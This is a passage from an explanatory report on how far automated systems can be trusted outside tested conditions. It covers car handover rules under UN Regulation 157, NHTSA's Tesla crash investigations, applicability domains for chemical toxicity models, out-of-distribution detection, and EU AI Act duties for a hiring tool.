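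An operational design domain (ODD) records the conditions a developer designed a system to handle, so it can be wider than the validated range. If a developer designed a system for dry and rainy weather but tested it on 500 dry journeys and ten rainy ones, rain would be inside the ODD but barely inside the validated range.

A system's operational design domain (ODD) matters most when the driver isn't supervising. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades automation in levels. At Level 2, the system steers and controls the speed, but the driver has to supervise it throughout. From Level 3 upwards, the driver may stop supervising while the system is in its ODD. According to UN Regulation 171, only these higher-level systems can, by definition, handle every situation reasonably expected within the ODD without the driver.

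### How a car hands over under UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane-keeping systems, which keep a car in its lane for long periods without driver input. The driver can activate the system only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The driver must also be belted in and able to take over, the system must have passed its self-check, and "environmental and infrastructural conditions" must allow it to operate. If any of these conditions is no longer met, the system must normally signal the driver at once to take over.

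The driver's availability is therefore one of the conditions. The system must have detected at least two signs of it, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, in the last 30 seconds. If it hasn't, it warns the driver, and after at most 15 seconds of warning it must begin a handover.

The timing of a handover depends on whether the car could have foreseen the problem. A motorway exit is a planned event, so the system has to signal early enough for the car to stop before the exit if the driver does nothing. Roadworks, bad weather and missing lane markings are unplanned events, for which the system must signal as soon as it detects them. The sequence is then:

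1. The system shows a visual signal and adds a sound or vibration. It keeps driving, and may slow down.
2. Within four seconds, the warning becomes stronger and includes vibration.
3. If the driver still hasn't responded, the system begins to stop the car. It must wait at least ten seconds from the first signal, unless there is a severe failure.
4. The car brakes with its hazard lights on, normally at no more than 4 m/s², and stops in the safest place it can reach.
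5. The system switches off, and the driver can't use it again until the next engine start.

This takes a lot of road. If the car keeps its speed for the ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², the distances are:

| Speed | Distance in ten seconds | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

A camera may not detect fog as early as a map can show an exit half a kilometre ahead. A car that detects a fog bank 200 metres ahead at 130 km/h reaches it in about 5.5 seconds, when the driver still has at least 4.5 seconds left to respond. The system can slow down, and must brake hard if a collision is imminent, but it still has to drive in conditions it has recognised as unsuitable. Developers therefore need to test a system somewhat beyond the conditions in which drivers may use it.

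The regulation leaves much of the detail to the manufacturer, which declares the types of situation that will trigger a handover. A technical service, the body that carries out approval tests, then assesses the system on a track and on public roads. For conditions these tests don't cover, it relies particularly on inspecting the manufacturer's safety approach, so approval can rest partly on documents rather than on a measured error rate.

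### Raising the limit from 60 to 130 km/h

The original regulation set a maximum speed of 60 km/h, which suits traffic jams better than free-flowing motorway traffic. GlobalAutoRegs' *ALKS* (2020) records that Germany proposed raising the limit to 130 km/h in September 2020, four months before the regulation took effect. The European Commission, China, South Korea, the UK and several other European countries broadly supported the proposal, while GlobalAutoRegs lists Japan, Canada and the United States as opponents. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted the higher limit in June 2022, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), and it took effect in January 2023.

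Germany can't have based its proposal on experience with cars approved under the regulation, because there were none. But raising the legal maximum to 130 km/h did not approve any car for that speed. Each manufacturer still has to declare a maximum speed based on how far ahead its sensors can reliably detect objects, and the system must choose a lower speed when conditions are worse. Above 60 km/h, the system must also be able to change lanes during an emergency stop, presumably because a stationary car in a fast lane is dangerous.

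The permitted speed range grew, but one requirement is weaker at the higher speeds. Up to 60 km/h, the system must avoid hitting a pedestrian who walks across the road in plain view. Above that, it only has to "implement strategies to reduce the potential for a collision". At the same deceleration, a car needs 4.7 times as much road to stop from 130 km/h as from 60 km/h, so the same requirement may have been impossible to meet at higher speeds.

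### Autopilot outside its intended roads

Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system that combines adaptive cruise control with a steering feature called Autosteer. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) states that Autosteer is intended for controlled-access highways, which vehicles enter and leave by ramps, unless it is used with a separate city-streets feature. Drivers could still switch it on elsewhere.

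In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry that was crossing a highway in Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but can't issue rules, recommended in 2017 that Tesla and five other manufacturers restrict systems like Autopilot to the conditions they were designed for, known as their operational design domain (ODD). It also asked the road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, to develop a way to verify that manufacturers did so. A very similar fatal crash followed in Florida in 2019. Tesla told the board that ODD limits did not apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver decides where using it is acceptable.

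NHTSA, which can order recalls, began its own investigation in August 2021 after eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) describes a review of 956 crashes. The agency set aside 489, for example because the data were insufficient or another driver was at fault. The other 467 fell into three groups:

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
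| The car hit something that an attentive driver had time to react to | 211 |
| The car left the road in low-grip conditions, such as on a wet surface | 145 |
| The car left the road after the driver had switched off Autosteer by accident | 111 |

The first group included 13 fatal crashes. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), investigators could work out how long the hazard had been visible for 109 of the group's crashes, and in 59 of those it had been visible for at least five seconds. The drivers had satisfied Tesla's checks on their attention, which suggests the checks were too weak to make supervision a reliable safeguard.

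These counts don't show how many crashes a highway-only limit would have prevented, because NHTSA did not divide them by type of road. Inattentive drivers can also hit stationary vehicles on highways the limit would allow. The evidence on road surface is clearer, because 31% of the 467 crashes happened in low-grip conditions, and NHTSA describes use in those conditions as outside Tesla's recommendations.

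Some individual crashes suggest that the type of road matters. In a fatal crash in July 2023, a Tesla on a rural highway in Virginia hit the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across its path. The highway had cross traffic, as did the road in the Florida crash seven years earlier.

### The December 2023 recall

On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars for a software update, though it said it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the five problems the update addressed. One was that drivers could engage Autopilot on roads other than highways. The update still let them do so, but required more attention from them as they approached traffic controls, such as traffic lights, on those roads.

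To apply stricter checks off-highway, the car has to detect that it is off-highway. Tesla therefore had a working input check, but used it to trigger a warning when it could have used it to prevent Autosteer from engaging.

The case for this choice depends on drivers paying attention, and NHTSA had just found that Autopilot did not keep them attentive. An attentive driver may benefit from steering assistance on a road with junctions, and a map error could cause a hard limit to switch the system off unexpectedly.

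In April 2024, on the day it closed the investigation, NHTSA opened another into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists "usage in environments the system is not designed for" among the subjects of the new investigation. The agency had already found 20 crashes of updated cars, in all three groups. In preliminary tests with the cabin camera covered, it could not identify any difference in when the warnings began. Drivers had to opt in to one part of the remedy and could turn it off while driving.

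By the end of 2025, 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8%, had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is an excellent completion rate, but it doesn't show whether the update made the cars safer. Judging that from the 20 crashes requires the number of miles that updated cars had driven, which NHTSA asked Tesla to provide.

### What a car can and can't detect

A car can measure its speed precisely, tell whether the driver has fastened the seat belt, and usually locate itself on a map. Limits based on these conditions are easy to enforce, although a map may be out of date.

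Grip is hard to judge by sight because a wet surface can look much the same whether or not the tyres are about to lose contact with it. Roadworks can move lanes, cover the old markings and leave the map wrong without changing the type of road. A developer can add software that flags scenes statistically unlike the driving system's training data, but it may flag harmless scenes and miss ice on a road that looks familiar.

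Camera-based systems can also fail to detect that their view is impaired. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system that relies on cameras alone. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021 and added software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) examines nine crashes, one of them fatal. In these crashes, FSD did not recognise common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the impact. Tesla estimated that a later update might have affected three of the nine.

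The visibility check and the driving system can fail together because both use the same cameras. STRmix's 7% estimate has a similar problem, since its input check and result can also fail together. A separate visibility sensor would make a joint failure less likely, though it would have its own blind spots.

S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues* reports that 3.2 million cars are now under investigation. In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* asked Tesla which visibility conditions FSD recognises, which it can't recognise, and how long after a visibility hazard appears it gives an alert. Any developer that relies on a car to check its own conditions should have this information before release.

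The problem also occurs at walking pace. Electrek reports that Tesla's Summon feature, which moves a car through a car park with no one at the wheel, failed to detect that snow had blocked its cameras, leading to at least two collisions with parked cars. Incidents occurred in a fraction of 1% of millions of Summon sessions, but the rate in snow could still be high.

### Why crash rates don't transfer between domains

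Suppose human drivers have one crash per million miles on motorways and four on other roads, and drive equally far on each, so their average is 2.5. If a system drives only on motorways and has 1.5 crashes per million miles, it crashes 50% more often than people do there, but it appears 40% safer when compared with their overall average.

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that regulators collect much of the public data on automated driving to monitor incidents, but people then use it to compare systems. They call this a domain mismatch. One example is California's reports on disengagements, which are occasions when a test car left automated mode. Companies choose their own routes and test conditions, so a company that tests on quiet roads can report fewer disengagements even if its software is worse. NHTSA's crash reports don't include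 the miles driven, and several reports may describe the same crash.

Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", a statement of the assumptions that connect the data to the claim. The evaluator starts with the claim and then works out what evidence it needs. The contract covers five kinds of mismatch, shown here with examples from driving:

| Mismatch | Example | What the contract must specify |
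|---|---|---|
| Construct | Treating few disengagements as proof of safety | The capability in question and why the outcome measures it |
| Exposure | Comparing crash counts without mileage | The miles or trips behind each count |
| Domain | Comparing motorway driving with all human driving | The conditions to which the claim applies |
| Capture | Counting only airbag crashes in one fleet and all reported crashes in another | How events enter the data |
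| Governance | Letting an operator choose the benchmark for its own cars | Who has the data, who builds the comparison and how independent they are |

A manufacturer's crash data can miss a large share of crashes. NHTSA found that Tesla mostly received crash data from its cars only when an airbag or similar device had deployed, and that airbags deploy in 18% of police-reported crashes. Comparing airbag crashes in one fleet with all police-reported crashes in another would make the first look more than five times safer even if the two were equally safe.

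Lin and colleagues discuss a study that compared human crash benchmarks with the crashes of Waymo's cars over 7.14 million miles without a human driver. They regard it as stronger evidence because it includes mileage, but its conclusions still hold only for matched roads and conditions. Waymo's involvement raises the same concern as the STRmix developer's analysis of its own program. Excluding operators would not solve this, because they hold the most complete data, so Lin and colleagues recommend open methods, outside audits and independent replication.

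Deaths are too rare to compare death rates using a study of 7.14 million miles. If human drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles, a system would need to drive roughly 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. Driving 7.14 million miles without a death would only rule out a rate more than about 42 times the human one. To get the same assurance for snow alone, an operator would need 300 million miles in snow. In practice, evidence for a single condition has to come mostly from less serious crashes, track tests and simulation.

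The evaluation contract is a useful checklist, but Lin and colleagues describe it as conceptual and leave its practical use to later work. It sets no minimum mileage, and nobody has to sign it. A company could disclose all its assumptions and still have too little evidence for its claim. A regulator would need to set a required level of performance and have the power to reject the comparison.

### Driverless cars and new cities

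Regulation 157 assumes that a driver can take over, so it doesn't cover a car with no driver. The United Nations lists 57 parties to the regulation, and each country controls its own traffic rules. In Britain, the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* says a car approved under the regulation should qualify for the official list of self-driving vehicles if its operational design domain includes the United Kingdom, though officials decide case by case. The UN forum has also worked on broader rules for automated driving.

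In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. Those standards mostly concern equipment and crash protection, so certification does not show that a car can drive itself safely in a particular city or in heavy rain. The federal regulator, NHTSA, can investigate and seek a recall once cars are on the road, and states can set their own conditions. Under rules that California introduced in 2018, a company seeking a permit to deploy driverless cars has to state their operational design domain (ODD) and certify that the cars can't drive themselves outside it.

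Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, began commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an audit of the company's certification the same day. *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) states that the agency will consider how far Tesla relied on treating some federal standards as inapplicable. That question concerns the vehicle's equipment, not the conditions in which its software has worked.

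Robotaxi operators usually enter a new city in stages. They map the streets and test with a person at the wheel, then run driverless trips for staff, and finally admit the public. Each stage can produce evidence about whether the cars are ready for the next. An operator that controls the whole fleet can also keep its cars off the road when a storm is coming, whereas a privately owned car has no dispatcher to do this. Storms can still arrive early, so robotaxis need to be able to stop safely in weather the operator would not have sent them out in.

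An ODD based on roads and weather also leaves out many events. CBT News reports that in November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over a software fix for school-bus violations. School buses stop on ordinary streets in good weather, so road and weather limits would not keep the car away from them.

Some evidence should carry over to a new city, such as how well the software recognises pedestrians in daylight, but results from a dry city can't show how it handles snow that hides the lane markings. Tesla told NHTSA that it plans to expand the Cybercab gradually to more vehicles and locations. Gradual expansion limits the harm from a mistake, but it widens the range of tested conditions only if Tesla measures how the cars perform in each new setting before removing the human supervisor there.

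## Calculating whether a new chemical resembles the tested ones

Rules for driving systems list conditions that people can recognise, such as rain or a motorway. Chemicals are harder to sort this way, because two molecules that differ by a few atoms can have very different effects. Toxicologists who predict those effects with software therefore calculate how closely a new chemical resembles the ones used to build their model. Machine-learning researchers have developed similar calculations for images and text.

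### Predicting toxicity from structure

A quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) is a model that predicts a chemical's effects from its structure. Using one is much cheaper than testing the chemical on fish or bacteria. To build a QSAR, the developer describes each tested chemical with numbers called descriptors, such as molecular weight, and fits a formula that relates the descriptors to the measured toxicity.

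The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body with 38 member countries, publishes guidance on these models. OECD (2007) includes a formula for toxicity to the fathead minnow, a small freshwater fish:

log LC50 = −0.723 × log Kow − 2.159

LC50 is the concentration that kills half the fish, and log Kow measures how much more readily the chemical dissolves in an oily liquid than in water. Each increase of 1 in log Kow divides the predicted LC50 by about five. The formula predicts an LC50 for any chemical with a log Kow, even one that harms fish in a different way from the 86 chemicals used to fit it.

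OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004) calls for "a defined domain of applicability". The applicability domain is the range of chemicals for which a model's predictions reach a given reliability. For example, a developer who has data on the alcohols from ethanol to heptanol can predict the effect of pentanol, whose molecular weight lies between theirs. Methanol is lighter than all of them and octanol is heavier, so both are outside the domain.

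### How regulators use the domain

The EU's chemicals law, REACH, lets a company submit a QSAR prediction instead of a laboratory test. *Annex XI General Rules for Adaptation of the Standard Testing Regime* (2020) requires the model to be scientifically valid, the substance to fall within the model's applicability domain, the result to be adequate for its regulatory purpose, and the company to document the method. The law on biocides (products that kill pests and germs) is stricter. According to ECHA, the EU's chemicals agency, a prediction may indicate that a biocide has a dangerous property but not that it lacks one.

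The developer defines the domain, the company reports where its substance falls, and the regulator checks. Under the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023), a regulator should normally disregard a prediction for a substance that is clearly outside the domain. Exceptions need a good reason, such as a laboratory test being technically impossible. For a substance near the boundary, the decision depends on other evidence, such as how well the model predicts similar chemicals. The framework sets no numerical thresholds, partly because scientists have not agreed on any.

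Drug regulators have a procedure for unfamiliar chemicals. Drugs contain traces of other substances, and some of these impurities may be mutagenic, meaning they damage DNA. The international guidance ICH M7 lets companies screen impurities with two models, one based on experts' rules and one on statistics. If neither predicts that an impurity is mutagenic, the company can usually treat it as non-mutagenic without testing it on bacteria. If one model places the impurity outside its domain, the European Medicines Agency's *ICH M7(R2) Questions and Answers* (2023) requires a further assessment, in which an expert can examine the structure, compare the impurity with similar tested chemicals or run another model.

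*Principles and procedures for handling out-of-domain and indeterminate results* (Amberg, Andaya and colleagues, 2018) describes such reviews. A statistical model did not recognise a phosphorus group in two impurities, but reviewers cleared both because two closely related chemicals had tested negative. Another impurity contained an oxime group and had to be treated as potentially mutagenic because the chemicals most closely related to it were mutagenic.

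Running another model seems the weakest of the three options. Models define their domains differently, so a company could try several until it found one whose domain included the impurity. A regulator could reduce this risk by asking for the results of every model the company ran.

### Leverage

The leverage method measures how far a chemical lies from the centre of the training data, relative to how widely those data are spread:

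h = x'(X'X)^-1 x

Here x lists the new chemical's descriptors, with a 1 in front for the formula's constant term, and X is a table with one such row for each training chemical. *Integrated In Silico Discovery of Thymoquinone Analogs Targeting the Keap1–Nrf2 Pathway*, a search for possible drugs for a motor neurone disease, uses the common warning level:

h* = 3(p + 1)/n

where p is the number of descriptors and n the number of training chemicals. The training chemicals' own leverages average (p + 1)/n, so the warning level is three times the average.

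With a single descriptor, the leverage simplifies to

h = 1/n + (x − mean)² / S

where S is the sum of the squared deviations from the mean. Suppose a developer fits a model to 50 chemicals whose log Kow values have a mean of 3.0 and an S of 50. The warning level is 3 × 2/50, or 0.12. A new chemical at 5.0 has a leverage of 1/50 + 2²/50 = 0.10, which is inside the limit. One at 5.5 has a leverage of 1/50 + 2.5²/50 = 0.145, which is outside.

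If toxicity follows a straight line, the predictions for these two chemicals are almost equally uncertain, because the uncertainty is proportional to √(1 + h), which is only 2% larger at 5.5 than at 5.0. The greater danger is that the relationship stops being linear somewhere beyond the data. In one series of aldehydes, for example, the link between log Kow and toxicity breaks down above ten carbon atoms. Leverage can't detect this because it is calculated without toxicity measurements.

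Collecting more chemicals doesn't necessarily move the boundary either. With one descriptor, the boundary is √5 (about 2.2) standard deviations from the mean, whether the developer has 50 chemicals or 5,000 with the same spread.

### Nearest-neighbour distance

Leverage can also miss gaps in the middle of the data. Suppose 25 of the 50 chemicals have a log Kow of 2.0 and the other 25 a log Kow of 4.0. The mean is still 3.0 and S is still 50, so the leverages are the same as before.

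| Log Kow of new chemical | Leverage | Distance to nearest training chemical |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.02 | 1.0 |
| 4.0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 5.0 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 5.5 | 0.145 | 1.5 |

A chemical at 3.0 has the lowest possible leverage, yet it is as far from its nearest training chemical as a chemical at 5.0 is. A method based on the nearest neighbours would reveal the gap. *Efficiency of different measures for defining the applicability domain of classification models* (Klingspohn, Mathea and colleagues, 2017) describes several such measures. One is the average distance to the five nearest training chemicals. Another averages the directions to those neighbours as well as the distances, so it is small when they surround the new chemical and large when they all lie on one side.

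Developers often measure the distance between whole molecules by counting the fragments they share. The Tanimoto coefficient runs from 0, for no fragments in common, to 1, for identical sets of fragments. Its value depends on which fragments the developer counts, so two chemicals can be similar using one list of fragments and dissimilar using another.

The developer must also choose a cutoff. *PGFS++* (2026), a paper on software that designs molecules, sets it at the average distance in the training set plus 1.5 standard deviations, which excludes 5.9% of the 775 training chemicals. In *QSAR-Guided Generative Framework for the Discovery of Synthetically Viable Odorants* (2025), a model gave 18,992 computer-designed molecules a score above 0.99. 93.0% of these were inside the domain with a similarity threshold of about 0.25, but only 55.7% were with a threshold of 0.40.

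Developers can also choose from many methods. The software library described in *Scikit-fingerprints* (2026) offers 11, so two developers with the same data could publish quite different domains.

### Training data are not test evidence

An applicability domain is defined almost the same way as a validated range, because both require a stated level of performance. But developers who use leverage or nearest-neighbour methods usually draw the boundary around the training data, regardless of how accurate the model's predictions are.

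Only chemicals the developer held back count as tests, because the developer fitted the formula to the known toxicity of the training chemicals. There may be very few held-back chemicals. The minnow formula was fitted to 86 chemicals and tested on eight others. Two of those eight were beyond the warning leverage, which leaves six tests inside the domain. Even if all six predictions had been close enough, the true error rate inside the domain could be as high as 39%.

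Tests on chemicals outside the training data can also support a prediction. According to OECD's framework, a substance may be outside the domain only because nobody had measured similar chemicals when the developer built the model. If the model later predicts new measurements of such chemicals well, its prediction for the substance becomes more credible. The framework gives more weight to similar chemicals that were not in the training set, because predicting them is closer to real use.

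Companies can widen a domain without such tests. Amberg and colleagues describe adding a drug, or a related chemical with a known result, to a model's training set, which is often enough to bring an impurity inside the domain. The added result is evidence about that family of chemicals, but it doesn't show that the revised model predicts the family correctly.

It is better to base the boundary on errors. Klingspohn and colleagues explain that a developer can work out how the error rate rises with distance and set the boundary where the rate reaches an agreed maximum. *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026) uses a related method for materials, choosing the cutoff that best separates cases already labelled as inside or outside the domain.

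The right similarity limit may differ between toxic effects, even for the same model. In *ToxLens*, Strømme, de Sá and Ascher (2026) trained a neural network to predict 11 kinds of toxicity and divided the test chemicals into four groups by their similarity to the training set. One of the measures they used was AUROC, the chance that the model scores a random toxic chemical above a random non-toxic one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The average AUROC rose from 0.77 in the least similar group to 0.86 in the most similar. For one effect on the oestrogen receptor, it rose from 0.71 to 0.96, while for mutagenicity it changed only modestly. A limit strict enough for the oestrogen receptor effect could therefore reject many usable predictions of mutagenicity.

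### Out-of-distribution detection

Machine-learning researchers call an input out-of-distribution if it comes from a different population than the training data. A detector scores each input and flags those beyond a threshold. Some detectors measure distance between features, the numbers a neural network computes from an input. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which *Quantitative structure–activity relationship to predict the anti-malarial activity* describes as closely related to leverage. Other detectors use the network's confidence, on the assumption that it is lower for unfamiliar inputs.

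Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither approach detects what it is supposed to. They trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis detector distinguished the dogs from the familiar images barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.537. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so it had not learned features that would separate them.

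Confidence was also poor at separating familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers with confidence thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. On average, those thresholds also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images. For a language model that judged relationships between sentences with 96.3% accuracy, the thresholds accepted over 90% of the examples from two other datasets. However, one of those datasets poses the same task, so the model may well have answered many of its examples correctly. Counting every accepted unfamiliar input as an error therefore does not measure how often the model's answers are wrong.

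The usual remedies help only in part:

- Developers can add an "other" category and train the network on examples of it. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other". It then recognised bottles and cans as "other" but often failed with hamsters and mice.
- They can train the network to be unsure about a collection of unrelated images. This improved most detection results, but it cut accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images.
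- They can use a larger network. Even the largest one tested left an error of over 5% on a hard benchmark, however well the detector used its features.

The networks in these tests date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may have better features, but some limits are theoretical. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) cites proofs that, without assumptions about the unfamiliar inputs, no method can be guaranteed to learn to detect them from examples. The training data show only what is familiar, and unfamiliar inputs could be almost anything.

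Estimating how probable an input is under the training data does not solve this problem. To decide whether the input came from a different source, a detector must compare that probability with the input's probability under the other source, which is unknown. Generative models have assigned higher probability to unfamiliar datasets than to the data they were trained on.

### Declining to answer when unsure

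In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence passes a threshold. Suppose a model makes 100 errors on 1,000 test chemicals. If it answers only for the 700 chemicals with the highest confidence scores, it might make 21 errors, or 3%, and a laboratory would test the other 300.

The developer can expect an error rate of about 3% in future use only if two assumptions hold. New chemicals must resemble the 1,000 test chemicals in their mix and in how the model's confidence relates to its errors, and the developer must have chosen the confidence threshold using chemicals other than those 1,000. If the model is highly confident but wrong about a new family of chemicals, it will still answer, and the error rate will rise, as it does with any imperfect input check.

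Klingspohn and colleagues distinguish two reasons a prediction is likely to be wrong. The chemical may be far from the training data, or it may lie close to the line between toxic and non-toxic, where the model could easily choose the wrong side. Distance measures address the first problem, while the model's confidence mostly addresses the second. In an earlier comparison on a single dataset, measures that used the classifier's output worked better than distance alone.

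A classifier's confidence is a poor check on inputs that were selected for high confidence. The molecule-design program in *PROFIS* searches for molecules that a classifier is confident about, so nearly everything it finds would pass a confidence threshold. The program therefore uses each molecule's similarity to the three nearest training examples as its check.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. For a model that classifies chemicals as toxic or non-toxic, a basic version works like this:

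1. The developer sets aside 99 chemicals with known toxicity that played no part in building the model.
2. For each of these, the developer subtracts the probability that the model gave to the correct answer from 1. A high score means a bad prediction.
3. For a 95% guarantee, the developer takes the 95th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.70.
4. For a new chemical, the set includes every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − 0.70, or 30%.

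If the model gives a new chemical a 90% probability of being toxic, the set contains only "toxic". At 60%, it contains both "toxic" and "non-toxic", so the user knows that the prediction is too uncertain to rule out either answer.

The guarantee follows because the new chemical's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, counting its own, so it has a 95% chance of being one of the 95 smallest. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, which will return both answers more often.

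The argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new chemical and the 99 others were equally likely to arrive in any order. A chemical from a family nobody had worked on before breaks this assumption.

The guarantee also holds only on average. The sets could contain the right answer for 882 of 900 familiar chemicals but only 68 of 100 unfamiliar ones, and the overall rate would still be 95%. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026) describes a version of this problem in drug discovery. Two compounds can be equally far from the training data and have the same uncertainty score, even though one comes from a region that few people have explored and the other from a region that companies repeatedly abandoned after signs of danger.

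Strømme and colleagues' results show how an average can mislead. They built prediction sets with a 95% target, and about 80% of the sets for acute oral toxicity contained both answers. None of the sets for the oestrogen-receptor effect did, so they seemed excellent even though this was the effect for which the model did much worse on unfamiliar chemicals.

A likely reason is that few chemicals have this effect. In a separate benchmark, only 20 of 599 did. A model that classified all 599 as inactive would be right 97% of the time, which meets a 95% target, but it would miss every active chemical. A developer can prevent this by calibrating each class separately, if there are enough active chemicals to calibrate with.

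Strømme and colleagues do not claim the formal guarantee for their sets. They had already used the same set-aside chemicals to choose the final version of the model, so those chemicals were no longer exchangeable with new ones.

### When resemblance misleads

A chemical made entirely of familiar parts can still behave in a new way. The OECD's guidance gives the example of esters, a common group of compounds, which usually have a mild narcotic effect on fish. Adding a halogen atom, such as chlorine, to a simple carbon chain does not change how the chain affects fish. But an ester with a halogen right next to its carbonyl group reacts with large molecules in the body and is far more toxic. A program that checks only whether each fragment appears in the tested chemicals could accept this molecule.

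The body can also change a chemical after exposure. Some dihydroxybenzenes are more toxic than models predict because they turn into reactive quinones, and a similarity check on the original chemical doesn't cover those quinones.

Conversely, chemicals from different classes can act in the same way. Phenols and anilines poison fish by the same mechanism, so one formula can cover both if their descriptors are within its range. Grouping them would be a mistake when predicting mutagenicity, because aromatic amines, the class that includes anilines, often cause mutations and phenols do not.

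Unfamiliarity is therefore an imperfect guide to error, as image-quality scores are in face searches. Amberg and colleagues measured how much unfamiliarity affects mutagenicity screening, using bacterial test results for 15,886 chemicals from company collections. Most of the chemicals had probably not been used to build the models.

| Statistical model | Rule-based model | Chemicals | Mutagenic in the bacterial test |
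|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Negative | 7,978 | 8.1% |
| Outside its domain | Negative | 2,027 | 11.8% |
| Outside its domain | Outside its domain | 1,558 | 11.8% |
| Outside its domain | Positive | 296 | 36.2% |

According to EMA's guidance, a mutagenic structure is unlikely to be outside a model's domain. In these data, more than one in nine of the chemicals in the second and third rows were mutagenic. That share is below the 17% for the whole collection but too large to ignore.

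The first row contains about 650 mutagens, and the second and third rows together contain about 420. If companies sent every chemical in the second and third rows for testing, they would test about 3,160 harmless ones to find the 420 mutagens, and would still miss the 650 that both models had classified as familiar and safe. Some of the 650 may be laboratory errors, since the bacterial test is not perfectly repeatable.

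The statistical model's score remained useful outside its domain. Among chemicals that the rule-based model cleared, 8.8% of those scoring below 0.2 were mutagenic, almost the same rate as when both models gave a negative result inside their domains. Among those scoring between 0.2 and 0.4, 17.1% were mutagenic. A company with a limited testing budget would do better to test the second group first than to treat all unfamiliar chemicals alike.

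## The EU AI Act and the proposed Validity Case

Toxicologists can calculate how far a new chemical lies from the tested ones, but there is no agreed measure of how far job applicants in one country differ from those in another. The European Union's AI Act, which covers hiring, education, policing and other fields, relies instead on a chain of duties. These run from the provider, which develops a system or places it on the market, to the deployer, which uses it. Most of them concern what the Act calls high-risk systems, including those that screen job applicants.

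### A hiring tool moves from Denmark to Portugal

Suppose a Danish company sells a tool that predicts whether an applicant will stay in a hotel job for at least a year. The company tested it on 2,000 people whom Danish hotels had hired, and its predictions were correct for 80% of them. A hotel group in Portugal buys the tool and uses it to reject applicants automatically.

The tool may do worse in Portugal even though the software is identical. Mukundan and colleagues give a standard formula that helps to explain why. Suppose an outcome depends on two things, X1 and X2, with weights β1 and β2, but the developer recorded only X1. The model then learns this weight for X1:

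b1 = β1 + β2 × Cov(X1, X2) / Var(X1)

The fraction is the average rise in X2 when X1 rises by one. Let X1 be the average length of an applicant's past jobs in years, and X2 whether the applicant is settled in the area. Each extra year adds one month to the expected stay, and being settled adds ten months. If each extra year in Denmark goes with a 20-percentage-point higher chance of being settled, the model learns a weight of 1 + 10 × 0.2 = 3 months per year.

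In Portugal, most applicants may have worked on seasonal contracts, so the length of their past jobs is unrelated to whether they are settled. The right weight there is one month per year of job length. For someone whose past jobs were two years shorter than average, the tool would subtract six months from the forecast instead of two.

### Duties that depend on the intended purpose

The Act's duties depend on a system's intended purpose, much as FDA's authorisations depend on intended use. The legal definition, quoted in Springlex's *Article 10 Data and data governance*, covers "the specific context and conditions of use" that the provider gives in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The setting is therefore part of the purpose, but the provider decides how to describe it. A brochure offering the tool to hotels across Europe would include Portugal in the intended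 purpose.

*Article 9* of the Act, in the European Commission's online edition, requires the provider to test the system before sale against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has set in advance. The thresholds must suit the intended purpose, but the Act sets no minimum. The provider must also evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse and reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. That could justify building in an input check, such as one that stops a tool from scoring jobs in untested countries, but the article does not specifically require one.

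Article 10 requires test data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose. The data must also take account of the system's intended geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting. Under Article 42, the law presumes that a system meets this second requirement if the provider trained and tested it on data reflecting that setting. This presumption is the closest the Act comes to a validated range, but it depends on the source of the data, whatever the test results. A tool that did badly in Portuguese tests would still benefit from it, although it could fail the thresholds under Article 9.

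The Danish data are enough if the company intends its tool only for Denmark, but probably not if it offers the tool to all of Europe. The company itself makes that judgement before the sale, so the process can already fail at this stage.

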